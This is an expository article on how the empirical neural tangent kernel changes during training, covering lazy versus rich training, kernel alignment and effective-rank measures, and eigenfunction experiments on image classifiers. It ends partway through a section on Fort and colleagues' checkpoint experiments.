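# How the empirical neural tangent kernel changes during training, and what it shows about feature learning

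## What the tangent kernel is and how its change is measured

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps so that the network's outputs on a set of examples move closer to the desired ones. All the outputs depend on the same weights, so a step that corrects the output on one example also shifts the outputs on others. The neural tangent kernel is a table that shows, for each pair of inputs, how strongly a training step on one changes the output on the other. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced the kernel in *Neural Tangent Kernel* and proved that it stays constant during training when a network is infinitely wide. In networks of practical size, it changes. The kernel computed from a network's actual weights at a given moment is called the empirical neural tangent kernel, or tangent kernel for short.

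Researchers study this change for two reasons. First, a network whose kernel never changes is equivalent to kernel regression, a much older and better understood method, so anything ordinary networks do beyond kernel regression must involve a change in the kernel. Second, the kernel can be decomposed into eigenfunctions, which are patterns over the data that researchers can plot and compare with known properties of the inputs. It is harder to establish whether those patterns describe what a network has learned at each stage of training, and the answer depends a good deal on what the kernel determines.

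### From gradients to the kernel

Write f(x) for the network's output on an input x, a single number for now, and θ for its P weights. The gradient of f(x) with respect to θ is a list of P numbers, one per weight, each giving the rate at which the output changes as that weight increases. Baratin, George and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Regularization via Neural Feature Alignment*, call this list the tangent features of x. For n inputs, the n lists form the rows of a matrix J, the Jacobian, with n rows and P columns. The tangent kernel is

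K = J J′

where the prime denotes the transpose. The entry for inputs i and j is the inner product of their tangent features. It is large when the two outputs respond to the same weights in the same direction, and zero when a small training step on one input leaves the other alone.

The kernel's role in training follows from the chain rule. Assume the loss is the squared loss L = ½ |f − y|², where f and y now stand for the vectors of n outputs and n targets, and that training follows gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero.

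1. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is J′(f − y), so the weights move as dθ/dt = −J′(f − y).
2. The outputs move with the weights, as df/dt = J dθ/dt.
3. Substituting the motion of the weights gives df/dt = −J J′(f − y), or

df/dt = −K(f − y).

The equation is exact for any differentiable network, wide or narrow, under gradient flow. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, stresses that the loss is a complicated surface with many minima as a function of the weights but a simple bowl as a function of the n predictions, so the difficulty lies entirely in K, which changes with the weights. For another loss, the derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs replaces f − y. The output for an input x outside the training set follows the same rule, df(x)/dt = −Σ K(x, xᵢ)(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ), so generalisation depends on the kernel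 entries between x and the training points.

### Each eigenvector has its own learning speed

An eigenvector u of K is a pattern of values over the n data points that the kernel only rescales, so K u = λ u, where λ is the eigenvalue. Since K is symmetric, it has n eigenvectors at right angles to one another, and the error f − y is a sum of components along them. While K stays constant, the component along eigenvector j shrinks as exp(−λⱼ t), independently of the others. A component with eigenvalue 5 therefore shrinks at five times the rate of one with eigenvalue 1, and a component with eigenvalue 0 does not shrink at all.

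Jacot and colleagues computed the three largest eigenvalues of this spectrum for 512 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, using a network with 10,000 units per layer, and got 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The leading eigenvector was almost constant over the digits, so such a network corrects a common offset in its outputs about 42 times as fast as it learns the next pattern. They then chose a target that differed from the starting function only along the second eigenvector and trained networks of width 100, 1,000 and 10,000. In theory, the network's function should move straight towards the target, and the wider networks stayed closer to that path.

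When the kernel changes during training, the same statement holds at each instant. Baratin and colleagues show that a small gradient step changes the outputs along eigenvector j by an amount proportional to λⱼ times the component of the loss gradient along that eigenvector, and they describe the eigenvalue as a local learning speed. A large eigenvalue makes a pattern quick to learn, but the network's outputs move in that direction only if the error has a component along it. The top eigenspace, which is the span of the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, therefore contains the directions in which the outputs can move most readily at that moment. These can differ from the directions already present in the outputs, so inferring one from the other requires evidence that they coincide.

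An eigenvector u has entries only for the data points in the kernel matrix. The eigenfunction extends it to a new input x by summing K(x, xᵢ) u(xᵢ) over those points and dividing by the eigenvalue λ. It agrees with the eigenvector on the original points. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (Lin, 2025) uses this sum, without dividing by λ, to turn each eigenvector into a score for any input.

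### Lazy and rich training

Why the kernel stays constant at infinite width is easiest to see in a network with one hidden layer of m units, f(x) = (1/√m) Σ aᵣ σ(bᵣ·x), whose weights start as independent random numbers of order 1. Each unit's contribution to the output is scaled by 1/√m, so the gradient for any one weight is of order 1/√m, and training moves that weight by about as much. Each weight's movement therefore changes the output by order 1/m, and the m units together change it by order 1, which is enough to fit the data. The kernel is an average over the units, and each term in the average changes by at most order 1/√m, so the kernel's change goes to zero as m grows.

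The theorem of Jacot and colleagues covers fully connected networks of any depth, with a smooth activation function and layer widths that go to infinity one after another. In this limit, the kernel at the start of training is deterministic and depends only on the depth, the activation function and the variance of the initial weights. It stays constant during training as long as the total size of the error signal over the training time stays bounded, which holds for squared loss. In their simulation of a depth-4 network, the kernel had grown visibly after 200 steps at width 500 but had hardly changed at width 10,000.

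Width turns out to be only one way of getting there. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, gave the name lazy training to the case where a model behaves throughout training like its linear approximation at the starting weights. They compared two rates during a gradient step: the relative fall in the loss and the relative change in the Jacobian. Training is lazy when the loss falls much faster than the Jacobian changes, and for squared loss a sufficient condition is

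|f₀ − y| · ‖D²f‖ / ‖Df‖² ≪ 1

where Df is the first derivative of the outputs with respect to the weights, D²f the second, and f₀ the starting outputs. In words: the distance the outputs have to travel is small compared with the distance over which the linear approximation holds. Multiplying the model's output by a large constant α divides the left side by α, as long as the initial output stays near zero, so almost any model becomes lazy under a large enough scale factor. The reverse also happens. If one normalises the hidden layer by 1/m in place of 1/√m, the units keep moving by a finite amount however wide the network is.

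In rich training, the kernel changes substantially. No threshold separates rich from lazy training, and a network can fall anywhere between them. The difference matters in practice, since Chizat and colleagues found that standard convolutional image networks lost accuracy when pushed into lazy training.

### One kernel per moment, one function per path

In rich training, the kernel at time t fixes only the direction of the next update. The function at the end is the starting function plus all the updates, each made with the kernel of its own moment:

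f_T(x) = f₀(x) − Σᵢ ∫ K_t(x, xᵢ)(f_t(xᵢ) − yᵢ) dt, with the integral running from 0 to T.

Domingos (2020) drew attention to this formula in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* and named the integral of K_t over the training path the "path kernel". In *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, Guo, He and Morel (2026) prove the formula in a few lines by applying the chain rule as above and then integrating. *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (2023) derives an exact version for the finite steps of real training, which sums the contributions of the individual steps.

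The title of Domingos's paper makes a stronger claim than the formula supports. In an ordinary kernel machine, each training example has one fixed coefficient for all queries. In the path formula, the coefficient changes with the query because it is an average of the error signal weighted by the tangent kernel between the example and the query.

The kernel at the end of training does not by itself determine what the network predicts, as a made-up example shows. Suppose there is one training point with target 1, the output starts at 0 everywhere, and the kernel entry between the training point and itself is always 1. The error then falls as exp(−t). Suppose also that the entry between the training point and a new input x is 0 until the error has halved, and 1 from then on. The output at x changes only while the error falls from 0.5 to 0, so it ends at 0.5. Final-kernel regression, which is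 ordinary kernel regression on the same training data using the kernel from the end of training, predicts 1 at x, even though both methods fit the training point exactly. Final-kernel regression comes close to the network only if the kernel reached its final form, up to overall scale, before most of the error was gone. Networks with small initial weights can meet this condition through silent alignment, in which the kernel aligns with the target while the loss is still nearly constant.

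### The measures of change

Two n × n matrices can differ in many ways, and the literature compares them with a few scores, each sensitive to only some of the differences.

Kernel-target alignment measures how much of the kernel's size lies along the target vector. Shan and Bordelon (2021), in *A Theory of Neural Tangent Kernel Alignment and Its Influence on Training*, write it as

A = y′Ky / (|y|² ‖K‖)

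where ‖K‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It runs from 0 to 1 and reaches 1 only when K is a multiple of yy′, a kernel whose sole learnable pattern is the target.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares any two kernels after subtracting the mean tangent feature from every input's tangent features. This subtraction replaces K with K_c = CKC, where C = I − 11′/n, I is the identity matrix and 1 is the vector of ones. CKA is then the normalised inner product Tr(K_c K′_c) / (‖K_c‖ ‖K′_c‖), where K′ is the second kernel. When the second kernel is yy′, CKA is a centred version of kernel-target alignment.

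*Deep learning versus kernel learning* (Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) defines kernel distance as one minus the normalised inner product of two kernel matrices. The matrices are not centred, and they usually come from the same network at two points in training. Kernel velocity is the distance between the kernels at two nearby points in training, divided by the time between them. Fort and colleagues used a spacing of 0.4 epochs, where an epoch is one pass through the training data.

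Effective rank measures roughly how many directions contribute substantially to the kernel. Dividing the eigenvalues by their sum gives a probability distribution, and the effective rank is the exponential of that distribution's entropy. If r eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is r.

A example with four data points illustrates these scores. The targets are y = (1, 1, −1, −1), and the kernel starts as the identity matrix I, so training on one point affects only that point. The kernel ends as I + yy′, where entries between different points are 1 if the points share a class and −1 if they don't. Raising the output on one positive example now also raises it on the other and lowers it on both negatives. The table also includes the final kernel multiplied by 100, and a kernel that has grown from I by the same amount as I + yy′ but along an irrelevant pattern, z = (1,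 −1, 1, −1).

| | I | I + yy′ | 100(I + yy′) | I + zz′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel-target alignment | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.19 |
| CKA with yy′ | 0.58 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.19 |
| Kernel distance from I | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Effective rank | 4.00 | 2.93 | 2.93 | 2.93 |
| Learning speed of y | 1 | 5 | 500 | 1 |

The eigenvalues of I + yy′ are 5, 1, 1 and 1, so the network now learns the pattern y five times as fast as any other. If the outputs started at zero and each kernel stayed fixed, the outputs would cover 39% of the way to the targets by time 0.5 under I, and 92% under I + yy′.

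None of the scores depends on the kernel's overall scale. The kernel in the third column drives all learning a hundred times as fast as the one in the second, but their scores are identical. Multiplying the kernel by a constant has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by it, and Jacot and colleagues suggest that the kernel's growth explains why their narrower networks converged faster than the wide ones. Shan and Bordelon found that growth alone did not explain the faster learning in a network with two hidden layers of 500 units, trained to tell odd digits from even ones. The network learned faster than it would have under its frozen initial kernel, even with that kernel scaled up to the size of the final one, which leaves the change in the kernel's shape as the explanation.

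Kernel distance and effective rank do not depend on the targets, so their values are the same whether the kernel grows along y or along z, though only growth along y helps with the task. Effective rank depends only on the eigenvalues, so the eigenvectors could all rotate without changing it. Kernel-target alignment depends on the kernel only through y′Ky and the norm, so it does not detect rotation among patterns orthogonal to y. The alignment curve could therefore stay flat while the network reorganised how it treats the inputs in ways unrelated to the labels.

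Centring removes the pattern in which all outputs rise or fall together. If the four-point kernel went from I to I + 11′, uncentred alignment would drop from 0.50 to 0.19 and CKA would stay at 0.58. Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment*, argue that centring is essential. In their example, half the data sit at one point with label −1 and half at another with label +1, and the kernel is the ordinary inner product plus 1. This is a very easy problem, but uncentred alignment is only 0.71, while the centred score is 1. They also measured how each score correlated with the accuracy of a set of kernels on five real datasets. The centred score's correlation was at least 0.94 on all five. The uncentred score did nearly as well on three, somewhat worse on a fourth (0.86), and had a correlation of −0.45 on the last. The drawback of centring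 is that it hides the shared rise or fall in outputs, which can be by far the fastest pattern to learn, as in the MNIST figures above.

Alignment also depends on sample size, so scores from different sample sizes are not comparable. An identity kernel on n points has an alignment of 1/√n with any target, which is 0.50 for four points, 0.10 for a hundred and 0.03 for a thousand. An alignment of 0.3 would therefore be unimpressive on ten points but striking on a thousand. This is consistent with a bound that Cortes and colleagues prove, in which the centred score on n samples differs from its value on the whole distribution by at most a term of order 1/√n.

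Kernel velocity depends on the spacing between measurements. The distance is one minus a cosine, which grows with the square of the angle for small turns. If a kernel turned steadily in one direction, halving the spacing would halve the reported velocity. A velocity is therefore hard to interpret without its spacing, and distances over short intervals do not add up to the distance over a long one.

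Kernel distance requires the initial kernel and alignment requires labels, so some researchers want a measure of richness that needs neither. *Decoupling Dynamical Richness from Representation Learning* (2024) argues that existing measures can misclassify a lazy network as rich because they depend on initial kernels, weight norms or labels. It proposes an alternative based on the tendency of rich training to produce low-rank representations.

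### Many outputs, many layers and tied eigenvalues

A classifier has one output per class, so the kernel has an entry for each pair of inputs and each pair of classes. Finding eigenvectors requires an ordinary matrix, which can be obtained in several ways. For n inputs and c classes, the per-class kernel keeps a single class and gives an n × n matrix, whose eigenvectors assign one number to each input. The flattened kernel puts all the entries in an nc × nc matrix, whose eigenvectors assign one number to each combination of input and class. For language models this full matrix is too large to store, so Lin approximates its top eigenvectors without building it. Averaging the per-class kernels gives what Shan and Bordelon call the traced kernel.

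In the infinite-width limit, the blocks between different classes vanish and the per-class kernels are identical, so any difference between classes is a sign of departure from that limit. The traced kernel hides such differences because it averages over outputs. For example, suppose one output has the kernel I + yy′ and another has I + zz′. The average would be the same if both outputs had the kernel I + (yy′ + zz′)/2.

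A layerwise kernel sums over the weights of only one layer. The layerwise kernels add up to the full kernel, so they are useful for finding which layers a change comes from. However, a layer with very large gradients can dominate the sum and obscure the other layers' contributions.

Eigenvectors are also not unique when eigenvalues are equal. Every nonzero vector is an eigenvector of the identity matrix. For I + yy′ the direction of y is well defined, but the other three eigenvalues are tied, so any three perpendicular directions in the remaining space serve equally well. The kernel determines only the subspace that the tied eigenvectors span. The solver chooses the directions within it arbitrarily, and a plot of them would show only that choice. Near-ties cause nearly as much trouble. If two eigenvalues are 1.01 and 1.00, a disturbance of 0.01 in the entry that couples their eigenvectors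 rotates both by about 32 degrees.

For this reason, Lin compares whole groups of eigenvectors with groups of candidate features. Each group spans a subspace, and the score is the sum of the squared inner products between the vectors of an orthonormal basis for one subspace and those for the other. The score does not depend on which orthonormal bases are used, and for two subspaces of dimension k it ranges from 0 to k. Two random subspaces of dimension k among n data points score k²/n on average, so scores for large subspaces need to be compared with this chance level.

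### The kernel depends on the weights and the optimiser

Two networks can compute the same function and have different kernels. Take f(x) = abx, with two weights a and b. At a = b = 1, the function is f(x) = x and the kernel is (a² + b²)xx̃ = 2xx̃ for a pair of inputs x and x̃. At a = 10 and b = 0.1, the function is the same, but the kernel is about 100xx̃. These two kernels differ only in scale, but the eigenvectors can change too. With two input coordinates and f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, writing w₂ as 10v leaves the function the same but multiplies the second coordinate's share of the kernel by 100 and turns the top eigenvectors towards that coordinate. The kernel's eigenfunctions therefore depend on both the function and how it is written in terms of weights.

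The equation df/dt = −K(f − y) assumes plain gradient descent, but most large networks are trained with Adam, which divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of its recent gradients. If we ignore momentum, the kernel for the outputs is then J P J′ instead of J J′, where P is a diagonal matrix of per-weight step sizes. Guo and colleagues derive a weighted path kernel of this form for Adam and the related method RMSprop. According to *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022), Adam behaves early in training much like a method that uses only the sign of each gradient, and the matching kernel pairs the gradient on one input with the signs of the gradient on the other. The same paper cites a proof that no kernel describes Adam in general when batches are large. This conflicts little with Guo and colleagues' result, because their P depends on the history of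 the gradients, and therefore on past errors, so their kernel doesn't depend only on the inputs and current weights.

Researchers, including Lin, often compute the plain kernel even for networks trained with Adam or its variant AdamW. The eigenvectors are still well defined, but their eigenvalues are no longer the speeds at which the network was learning, so other evidence is needed to show that they mean anything.

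### Two meanings of "feature"

The word "feature" has different meanings in kernel theory and in interpretability research, which tries to work out what trained networks compute. Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) compare the two in *Alternating Gradient Flows*. In interpretability research, a feature is a component of the network, such as a direction in the space of its internal activations, that corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as a part of speech or a curve in an image. This definition has no settled mathematical form. In kernel theory, the features are the tangent features, and feature learning means that the tangent kernel changes during training. Kunin and colleagues remark that this definition, though precise, offers little interpretability.

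Either kind can occur without the other. In the four-point example, the kernel's growth along z is feature learning in the theorist's sense, but it is irrelevant to the task. A lazy network with a suitable initial kernel can learn a recognisable pattern without any change in its tangent features.

Eigenfunctions might connect the two vocabularies. An eigenfunction assigns a number to every input, as does a detector for nouns or curves, so we can compute how well they match. Lin conjectures that the top eigenfunctions in trained networks track such recognisable properties, and presents this as an empirical hypothesis that existing theory does not imply. Testing it requires a property specified independently of the kernel, a comparison with simpler methods, and care with tied eigenvalues. Even a good match would leave open whether the network uses the property to produce its outputs, since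 the kernel describes how those outputs would respond to further training.

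## Eigenfunctions that take on the shape of the classes

When a network's inputs have only two coordinates, each eigenfunction of its tangent kernel can be plotted as an image. Baratin and colleagues did this for a small classification task. They drew points at random from the square [−1, 1]² and labelled each point +1 if it fell inside a central disk and −1 if it fell outside. The disk's radius is √(2/π), about 0.80, so the disk covers half of the square. They trained a fully connected network with 6 layers of 256 units on 500 of these points, and computed the kernel on a separate 50 × 50 grid at several moments in training.

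### A ring among the eigenfunctions

Their figure has a row for each training iteration shown and a column for each eigenfunction, ordered by eigenvalue. The patterns in the first row, at iteration 0, depend only on the architecture, the random weights and the inputs, not on the labels. In a companion test on one-dimensional inputs, the eigenfunctions of an untrained network resembled sine waves, with the lowest frequencies first. In later rows of the disk figure, patterns with circular symmetry appear in the leading columns, and some of them trace the boundary between the classes. The spectrum also becomes steeper, with the 20th eigenvalue falling from 1.5% of the first at iteration 0 to 0.2% at iteration 2000. As a result, the network goes from learning the leading pattern about 67 times as fast as the 20th to learning it 500 times as fast.

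Circular symmetry alone would be weak evidence of feature learning. In the infinite-width limit, a fully connected network's initial kernel depends only on the lengths of the two inputs and the angle between them, so round patterns can occur before any training. The ring's position at the class boundary and its rank among the leading patterns are more informative. The ring also doesn't just reflect which points the network trained on, because the grid is separate from the training set.

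A ring could become the leading eigenfunction either because training enlarges the eigenvalue of an existing pattern or because it creates a new pattern. Lobo, Loureiro and colleagues (2026) prove in *How does feature learning reshape the function space?* that both effects occur in a two-layer network after one large gradient step. Eigenvalues aligned with the target grow, and the leading eigenfunctions mix with one another. Their result is about the kernel of the network's hidden features, which is only the output layer's contribution to the tangent kernel, so it supports this account of the disk by analogy.

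### A portrait as the target

In *Neural Spectrum Alignment*, Kopitkov and Indelman (2019) had already published similar pictures for a more detailed target. They trained a network to reproduce the Mona Lisa by predicting brightness from position in the image. The network had 6 layers and 264,193 weights and was trained on 10,000 positions for 600,000 steps.

At step 20,000, the first few eigenvectors look strikingly like the portrait. By step 600,000, the leading eigenvectors resemble it less and look like various parts of the picture. Kopitkov and Indelman attribute this to the learning rate, which they lowered every 100,000 steps. After each reduction, the target's share in the leading eigenvectors fell and spread over more of them. The network reproduced the portrait very closely at the end, even though its individual eigenvectors resembled it less by then. A single eigenvector is therefore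 a poor measure of how much a network has learned, and the span of a group of them is a better one.

By that measure, the alignment was strong. The top 20 of the 10,000 eigenvectors held 90% of the target's squared length for almost the whole run, and the top 200 held about 98%. Some of this alignment probably required no learning, because leading eigenvectors tend to be smooth and a portrait consists largely of smooth areas of light and dark. The remaining error was mostly fine-grained noise, and by the end of the run 90% of that error lay outside the top 4,000 eigenvectors.

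In the same experiment, Kopitkov and Indelman found that the network's outputs lay almost entirely in the span of the top few hundred eigenvectors, on test points as well as training points. This bears on whether eigenfunctions describe what a network has learned or only what it could learn next. The result would be expected with a fixed kernel, because every update lies mostly in the top eigenspace, but they knew of no theoretical reason for it when the kernel changes.

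The output layer supplies part of a reason. The output is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations, and each activation is the gradient of the output with respect to its own output weight. The vector of outputs is therefore f = Ja, where a contains the weights and bias of the output layer and zeros for all other weights. For eigenvectors uⱼ of unit length, it follows that

Σ (uⱼ·f)² / λⱼ ≤ |a|²

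where the sum runs over the nonzero eigenvalues. Unless the output weights are large, the outputs can have only a small component along an eigenvector with a small eigenvalue. This holds at every moment of training and for any target, so a network that has fitted its target will tend to have the target in its upper eigenspaces. Resemblance late in training is thus partly a by-product of the fit. A pattern that appeared in the kernel before it appeared in the outputs would be stronger evidence that the kernel had changed in a useful way.

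### An image network

A photograph has thousands of coordinates, so nobody can plot an eigenfunction over all possible photographs. For image networks, Baratin and colleagues used scores instead. Their main case was VGG19, a 19-layer convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They computed kernels on batches of 100 images, some from the training set and some from the test set. With ten outputs per image, each flattened kernel was a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix.

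By the time the network classified every training image correctly, its kernel's largest eigenvalue and average eigenvalue had both grown more than 100-fold. The large eigenvalues grew faster than the small ones. The effective rank dropped early in training to less than 10% of its initial value, and the top 40 of the 1,000 eigenvalues came to make up more than 70% of their sum (the trace), compared with 4% if all were equal. The curves for training and test images were very similar, so the concentration was not limited to images the network had trained on. Over the same period, the centred alignment (CKA) between the kernel and the labels rose, as it did in a ResNet18, another convolutional network, on the same photographs and in a fully connected network on MNIST digits.

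Seleznova, Weitzner and colleagues (2023), in *Neural (Tangent Kernel) Collapse*, offer a simple model in which these two trends go together. In trained classifiers they found that kernel entries are larger for two images of the same class than for images of different classes, which gives the matrix a block pattern. Their model keeps only three values: one for an image with itself, one for two images of the same class, and one for images of different classes. Suppose these values are 1, 0.5 and 0.1, with ten classes of ten images each. For a single output, the eigenvalues are then:

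- 14.5 for the pattern in which all images move together;
- 4.5 for each of the 9 patterns that separate the classes;
- 0.5 for each of the 90 patterns that separate images within a class.

Ten of the 100 directions account for 55% of the trace, and nine of those ten represent differences between classes. A stronger block pattern would both lower the effective rank and raise the alignment with the labels.

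Baratin and colleagues also computed the alignment for each layer's share of the kernel. Several intermediate layers scored above 0.5, but the very top layers scored relatively low. The researchers had expected the score to increase gradually from input to output, and they had no intuitive explanation for this result.

The output layer's low alignment is largely a result of its structure. The weights that produce one class's score do not affect the other classes' scores. If the kernel uses these raw scores, the output layer's part of it therefore has no entries between different classes and repeats the same block for each class. Every eigenvalue then occurs at least ten times, which caps the alignment at 1/√10, or 0.32, without centring and at 1/3 with it, however well the layer separates the classes. The same cap applies to the infinite-width kernel and to the model of Seleznova and colleagues,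 which both lack entries between classes. It does not apply to the layers just below the output layer, so their low alignment remains unexplained. The intermediate layers exceeded the cap, with alignments above 0.5, which suggests that they coupled the outputs for different classes.

### Training on wrong labels

The kernel's alignment with the training labels might rise merely because the network memorises its training set and the kernel comes to fit each label individually, whether or not the label is right. To examine this, Baratin and colleagues replaced some of the training labels with random ones and left the test labels correct.

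When half of the labels were random, the effective rank still fell early, to less than 20% of its initial value. When the noise was heavy, the effective rank on training images stayed low while test accuracy improved, and rose again when test accuracy started to fall. Baratin and colleagues suggest that effective rank is a good proxy for the network's effective capacity. The alignment of individual layers tended to peak at about the same time as test accuracy.

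While test accuracy was still rising, alignment reached a much higher value on test images with their correct labels than on training images with their noisy ones. Memorisation cannot explain the high score on test images, because the network never trained on them. However, a gap between the two scores would appear even if the network had no particular resistance to memorising noise, because noisy labels themselves lower the CKA. For example, if half of the training labels were random draws from the ten classes, a kernel that depended only on the true classes and had a CKA of 1 with the correct labels would have a CKA of only about 0.25 with the training labels.

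The comparison rules out memorisation as the whole explanation, though the later rise in effective rank suggests that some took place. The comparison also cannot distinguish valid features from shortcuts. For example, if photographs of ships nearly always show water, a kernel that responded to water would also align with the correct test labels.

High alignment at one point in training is also not enough to show feature learning. *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime* (2026) reports that the labels have larger components along the top few eigenvectors even in the regime where the kernel stays nearly fixed. The increase in alignment that Baratin and colleagues measured during training is better evidence, because a fixed kernel could not produce it.

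### Easy and hard examples

Baratin and colleagues next asked whether the kernel aligns with some examples before others. They trained a fully connected network with 6 layers of 80 units on 10,000 ordinary MNIST digits and 1,000 hard examples. The hard examples were digits with random labels in one version and handwritten Japanese characters from the KMNIST dataset in the other. They computed alignment separately on equal-sized samples of easy and hard examples.

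Alignment rose faster and higher on the easy examples in both versions. Alignment on the Japanese characters, which have real structure to learn, also increased later in training. Deeper networks showed a larger peak difference between the two groups, but the difference stayed high for fewer iterations. Some of the delay could come from the hard examples' rarity rather than their difficulty, because they were outnumbered ten to one and so contributed less to each training step.

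In a follow-up, *Lazy vs hasty*, George, Lajoie and Baratin (2022) avoid the imbalance and test what the change in the kernel contributes. They trained two copies of a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 from the same initial weights, one normally and the other using the output scaling of Chizat and colleagues, with a factor of 100, to keep its kernel almost constant. Because the normal copy learned faster overall, they compared the two at equal average training loss. They also sorted the training images into ten equal groups by how often other networks classify each image correctly when they haven't trained on it.

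Both copies learned the easy groups first, but the difference between groups was larger in the normal copy. The result was similar when 15% of the images had wrong labels. Both copies at first learned only the correctly labelled images, while the loss on the wrongly labelled ones rose. The copy with the nearly constant kernel began to memorise wrong labels when its loss on the correctly labelled images was still 1.5. The normal copy began at 1.25, so it had learned more of the correct labels by then, and it reached a better test loss. Training with a fixed kernel therefore already favours easy examples, and a changing kernel strengthens this effect.

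### Selection and compression

Baratin and colleagues interpret their results as feature selection combined with compression. The kernel stretches along a few directions useful for the task, and learning becomes relatively slow in the others. A large network then behaves as if it had less capacity than its number of weights would suggest, which could help explain why it generalises.

They illustrate the idea with a linear model and an algorithm they call SuperNat. After each gradient step, the algorithm rescales the features to lower a bound on the model's capacity to fit random noise. The rescaling multiplies each eigenvalue λⱼ by |uⱼ·g|, up to a common factor, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs. Learning speeds up in directions where the error is large and slows down in the others. In a regression problem with one useful feature, ten noise features and 50 training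 points, SuperNat stretched the kernel along the useful feature and eventually stopped learning along the noise features. It had a lower test error than ordinary gradient descent.

In SuperNat, the rescaling is part of the algorithm. They call it a working hypothesis that a nonlinear network does something equivalent on its own. To support this indirectly, they built a complexity measure that multiplies the size of each weight update by the size of the tangent features at that step, then sums these products over all training steps. Among the measures they compared, only theirs and one earlier measure followed the gap between training and test performance as they varied the networks' width and the share of wrong labels.

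This selection can also do harm. Baratin and colleagues warn that a network that explains most of the data with a few highly predictive features may come to depend on coincidental cues. George and colleagues found that normal training also prioritizes examples in which an easy but spurious cue agrees with the label. The kernel's "task-relevant" directions are relevant to the training labels, which may not reflect the task the designer intended.

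### Later revisions

Later evidence supports the early drop in effective rank better than the idea that a later rise signals overfitting. In *Beyond Scaling Curves*, Nikolaou, Krippendorf and colleagues (2025) trained networks on 2,000 correctly labelled photographs from four classes. In some runs, they reduced the variety within classes by replacing some photographs with slightly noisy copies of others from the same class. The effective rank on test images fell and then rose. In runs with more varied training sets, it rose further and accuracy was better. A late rise can therefore occur without any wrong labels, and the researchers attribute it to the network learning more features within each class. They rescale all gradients to equal length before computing the rank, so their values are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

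In *Collective variables of neural networks*, Tovey, Krippendorf and colleagues (2024) found that the entropy of the eigenvalues (the logarithm of the effective rank) usually dropped at the start of training on MNIST, then stayed low in small networks but rose again in larger ones. They saw no drop in a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. But they measured their larger models only every 10 to 1,000 epochs, often on samples of 20 data points, so they could easily have missed a brief drop at the start.

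Label alignment often rises during training, but not always. Nikolaou and colleagues found that it barely changed in fully connected networks that either trained on only 100 images or had only 8 units per layer, even though the leading eigenvectors were rotating. Kopitkov and Indelman, like Baratin and colleagues, saw stronger alignment in deeper networks. The evidence on width is mixed. Kopitkov and Indelman concluded that it has only a minor effect, but *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023) reports that the alignment of the final kernels differs noticeably between widths on CIFAR-5M, a much larger relative of CIFAR-10.

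A kernel can also become better suited to a task without its eigenfunctions resembling the target's components more closely. In *Training Dynamics of Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Kalvankar (2026) trained networks with one hidden layer to fit a sum of waves around a circle. At widths of 128 and 256, the networks reached a lower loss when their kernel could change than when it was frozen at its starting value. The kernel had become stronger along the slowest waves, but its eigenspaces matched the waves no better than before, and matched several of the faster ones less well. Most of the benefit came from the eigenvalues, which a plot of the eigenfunctions alone would not show. At width 1,024, the networks with the frozen kernel reached the lower loss.

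## Fast kernel change in the first epochs of a ResNet, and slow change after

Baratin and colleagues found that the kernel's effective rank fell early in training in their image networks. Fort and colleagues timed the kernel's change more closely, measuring how long the fast phase lasts, whether the kernel stops changing afterwards, and after what point training could succeed with the kernel held fixed.

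Their main network was ResNet20, a 20-layer convolutional network. They trained it on CIFAR-10 for 160 epochs and on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes, for 200. They used stochastic gradient descent, which bases each step on a small random batch of images (a minibatch). The learning rate started at 0.1 and dropped tenfold at scheduled points, the earliest at epoch 60.

### The kernel at many checkpoints

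Fort and colleagues computed the kernel at many points in a training run and measured the kernel distance between every pair of points. The kernel changed rapidly in the first few epochs and more slowly afterwards. Kernel velocity, measured over intervals of 0.4 epochs, fell steeply during those first epochs and then levelled off at a low value.

They also tracked which hidden units were active for each image, meaning which units output a positive number rather than zero. When a unit outputs zero for an image, that image's gradient for the unit's incoming weights is zero, so the tangent features change whenever a unit switches on or off. The share of units that switched between two checkpoints changed over training in the same way as kernel distance.

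The scheduled drops in the learning rate might have produced the slow phase, since smaller steps alone would slow the kernel's change. Fort and colleagues therefore repeated the CIFAR-10 run with a constant learning rate. The kernel again changed very quickly at first, then kept changing at a slow, constant velocity.

A kernel can change at a constant velocity without moving far from where it started. Suppose that kernels 0.4 epochs apart always differ by 0.0001 in kernel distance. After ten such intervals, a kernel that turned steadily in one direction would be about 0.01 from its starting point. A kernel that took each step in a new random direction would be about 0.001 away, and one that only fluctuated around a fixed point would still be about 0.0001 away. Minibatch noise could cause either the random steps or the fluctuation. Distances between widely separated checkpoints distinguish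 these cases, and Fort and colleagues take the distances they measured as evidence that the kernel keeps evolving. However, kernel distance does not show which eigenvectors change, so the slow phase could bring new patterns into the top eigenspace or only make small adjustments among many minor ones.

### Copies trained with different noise

Fort and colleagues also tested how much the outcome of training depends on chance in the early epochs, using a method from Frankle and colleagues. They trained a parent network to a chosen epoch, copied it, and trained the copies (the children) to the end on different random minibatches. The children started with identical weights, so any difference between them at the end came from the minibatches.

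To compare two finished children with weights w and w′, they tested networks along the straight line between them and computed the error barrier:

barrier = max R(αw + (1 − α)w′) − ½(R(w) + R(w′))

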